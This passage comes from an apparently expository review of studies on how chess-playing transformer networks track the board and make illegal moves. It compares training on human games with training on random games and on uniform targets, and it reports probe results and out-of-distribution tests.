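Always playing the most likely move also favours networks trained on skilled games. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves and a network gives illegal moves a total probability of 5 per cent, including 4 per cent on one move. If the network was trained on random games and divides the remaining 95 per cent equally among the legal moves, each gets about 3.2 per cent, so the network plays the illegal move. If it was trained on skilled games and gives one legal move 38 per cent, it plays that move, and the same error does not affect the result.

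Balogh and Jelasity also sampled from each network's four most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. Against the random opponent, the human-trained network's failure rate rose from 11 to 25 per cent, while that of the network trained on random games rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. This would fit with the human-trained network having made fewer mistakes earlier partly because only its most likely move was used. But sampling also weakens the network's play, so longer games could account for part of the increase.

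Near-ties may therefore hide an advantage of random training. The two networks made illegal moves at about the same rate, even though a small error is more likely to change the top choice of the network trained on random games. This suggests that the random-trained network gives less probability to illegal moves overall. Balogh and Jelasity find that the moves a network gives at least 1 per cent probability match the legal moves better after random training. But the 1 per cent threshold penalizes even a perfect predictor of skilled play, as it does in the Othello and Manhattan tests.

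### Returning to familiar positions

Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that networks trained on large skilled collections tend to return to familiar positions. Even when White plays at random, Black's sensible replies keep part of the board looking like an ordinary game. To test this, they replaced the opening moves from human games with random ones.

| Opening | Fails against a random opponent | Fails against the opponent seeking illegal replies |
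|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from human games | 11% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The human-trained network becomes less reliable as its positions become less familiar. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that it doesn't capture the true rules for how moves change the board. That is fair as a claim about exact knowledge of the rules, but the size of the drop in reliability is hard to interpret. A game that starts with 60 random moves has 90 left before the training limit, compared with 140 after an ordinary opening. Karvonen's results also suggest that the network will imitate weak players after a random opening, and weak players take longer to win.

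The original comparison gave each network openings from its own training games. The network trained on random games therefore had a familiar kind of opening and a familiar kind of opponent, while the human-trained network had only the familiar kind of opening, which makes its low failure rate more impressive. A fair test would start both networks from the same positions, some from human games and some from random ones. The tests with longer random openings covered only networks trained on the 16 million human games, so they don't show how well a network trained on random games would perform from human openings.

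### Uniform targets on human positions

The most informative comparison is between two networks trained on the same 16 million human games. One learned to predict the move played, and the other learned to spread its probability over all the legal moves. Against a random opponent, the first had a failure rate of 11 per cent and the second 91 per cent. Since both trained on the same positions, the difference must come from what they learned to output.

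Other measurements suggest that the network with the uniform targets tracked the board at least as well as the ordinary network. On unseen human games, it made an illegal move about once in 5,000 positions, compared with once in 670 for the ordinary network. It recognised 61 per cent of checkmates and stalemates, compared with 31 per cent. Probes could read the board about equally well from either network. On squares that held a piece, or that the probe predicted held one, accuracy was 92.6 per cent with uniform targets and 91.8 per cent without.

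The network with uniform targets had lost any preference for good moves. Its games against the random opponent lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50 for the ordinary network, and three-quarters of them ended in the "other" failures, which probably occur after move 150. Per reply, it made illegal moves only slightly more often than the ordinary network. A network can therefore fail in nearly every game and still contain as much information about the board as one that rarely fails. The 67 per cent failure rate after random training is equally weak evidence that a network tracks the board poorly.

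The comparison doesn't show that predicting skilled play requires the whole state. It also doesn't show what a network would learn from random games, because this network was trained on uniform targets, which covered every legal move in each position. A random game records only one legal move per position, and its positions are very different from those in human games.

Against weak opponents, networks trained on uniform targets lasted up to nearly three times as many moves. Balogh and Jelasity count this in favour of the uniform targets, as a sign of more consistent rules. But a game can run long either because the network avoided errors or because it failed to win.

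Repeating the experiments with networks based on LLaMA, a newer design that encodes the distance between tokens instead of giving each place its own vector, produced a similar pattern. Failures against a random opponent rose from 23 to 89 per cent when uniform targets replaced the moves played. These networks could sometimes continue legally past move 150, especially after training with uniform targets. But most errors across the LLaMA networks came before that point, so untrained places in the sequence can't fully explain their failures. A tendency to play on instead of winning would still give them more chances to fail.

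### Boards that probes read and moves that networks make

If the networks chose moves using the board that a probe can read, errors in that board should lead to illegal moves. One of the five opponents played moves intended to cause such errors. The resulting probe errors were large, but the human-trained network played an illegal move in only about 6 per cent of its games, fewer than against random moves. Only 19 per cent of these illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board. In the other cases, that board was accurate enough to rule out the move, but the network played it anyway.

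Training the network and probe together had little effect on failures either. The probe could then read the board almost perfectly in the networks trained on the largest collections, but failures against a random opponent fell only from 11 to 8 per cent after training on human games, and rose from 67 to 70 per cent after training on random games. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the direction of activation change that would most improve the probe's reading of the board with the direction that would most improve next-token prediction. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every network. The researchers conclude that the board read by the probe has a limited causal connection with the network's moves.

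This seems to contradict Karvonen, who changed the moves by editing the network's internal board, but the two studies looked at different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where most of the computation that selects a move is already finished. Karvonen's edits applied to earlier layers, and in the 16-layer network the board was easiest to read at layer 12. A transformer could use the board in its middle layers and carry an unused copy to the last one. Perpendicular directions are also weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The results show that a readable board in the last layer doesn't guarantee legal moves, but they give little evidence about whether earlier layers use the board.

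The probes allow a rough comparison of the training sets. On occupied squares, they were right 88 per cent of the time for the network trained on 10 million random games and 92 per cent for the one trained on 16 million human games. With 500,000 training games each, accuracy was 60 per cent for random games and 75 per cent for human games from Millionbase. Human games therefore produced no deficit like the one in Othello. But Balogh and Jelasity tested each network on its own kind of game, and human positions are probably easier to guess because many pieces stay on or near their usual squares.

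### Tracking random games after training on human ones

Chess-World-Model tests state tracking directly rather than through next-move prediction. Walker and Lyons trained networks of four designs on 10 million human games to output the complete state after every move. They count a state as correct only if all 75 labels are right. The table gives the range across the four largest networks, which have 35 to 43 million parameters.

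| Test games | Average length in moves | States completely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 69 | 99.95–99.99% |
| Random, cut to the lengths of the human games | 69 | 96.6–99.0% |
| Random, full length | 328 | 61–81% |

The networks learned to track human games almost perfectly but made many more errors in random games of the same length. The transformer's error rate rose from 0.04 to 2.6 per cent. The same 1,968 combinations of starting square, destination and promotion occur in the training games and the random test games, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the increase. Memorised openings don't explain the success on human games. About 17 per cent of the human test positions followed a move sequence that also appears in the training games, but accuracy on the rest was at least 99.93 per cent.

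The networks track the board in full-length random games better than the drop in accuracy suggests, because many of the errors concern the two move counters, which reach values in long random games that are rare in human ones. Without the counters, the networks got between 81 and 92 per cent of the states right. With all the labels, the transformer's accuracy was 99.99 per cent in the first 20 moves, 80 per cent around move 170, and almost zero after move 400.

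These networks were given the correct board as a target at every step, so the test doesn't directly measure what networks learn from next-move prediction. It does show that networks can learn most of the rules for updating the board from human games when they are trained to do so, and that they can still lose track of the board when play becomes unfamiliar. Walker and Lyons did not train a second set of networks on random games, which might have had the opposite weakness.

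A network can also play an illegal move because it has not learned the rules well enough, even if it represents the position correctly. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) gave their network the whole board, so it did not have to track the position. They trained it on about 528 million positions from human games, each paired with the move that Stockfish rated best. On familiar kinds of position, all 1,000 of its moves in each test were legal. On kinds that never occurred in training, such as boards with three white queens or a shuffled back row, at least 96 per cent were legal in every test but one. In that test, which used artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent were legal.

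Training on best moves alone can thus teach a network to generalise the rules well beyond its training positions, even though such records never directly show that a bad move is legal. This generalisation is limited when a whole kind of situation is missing from the training targets. Marosi and Antal (2026, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*) found that a network never trained to predict replies to check gave about half its probability to moves that left the king in check, although it ranked the legal replies nearly as well as an ordinary network.

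Both kinds of weakness could contribute to the failures against Balogh and Jelasity's opponents. They sorted the errors by type and point out that only two types clearly indicate a wrong board: moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The most common errors consistently included choosing a piece that couldn't legally move, perhaps because it didn't block a check, and making illegal moves such as jumping over a piece or castling when it wasn't allowed. A network could make these mistakes because it had either the position or the rule wrong.
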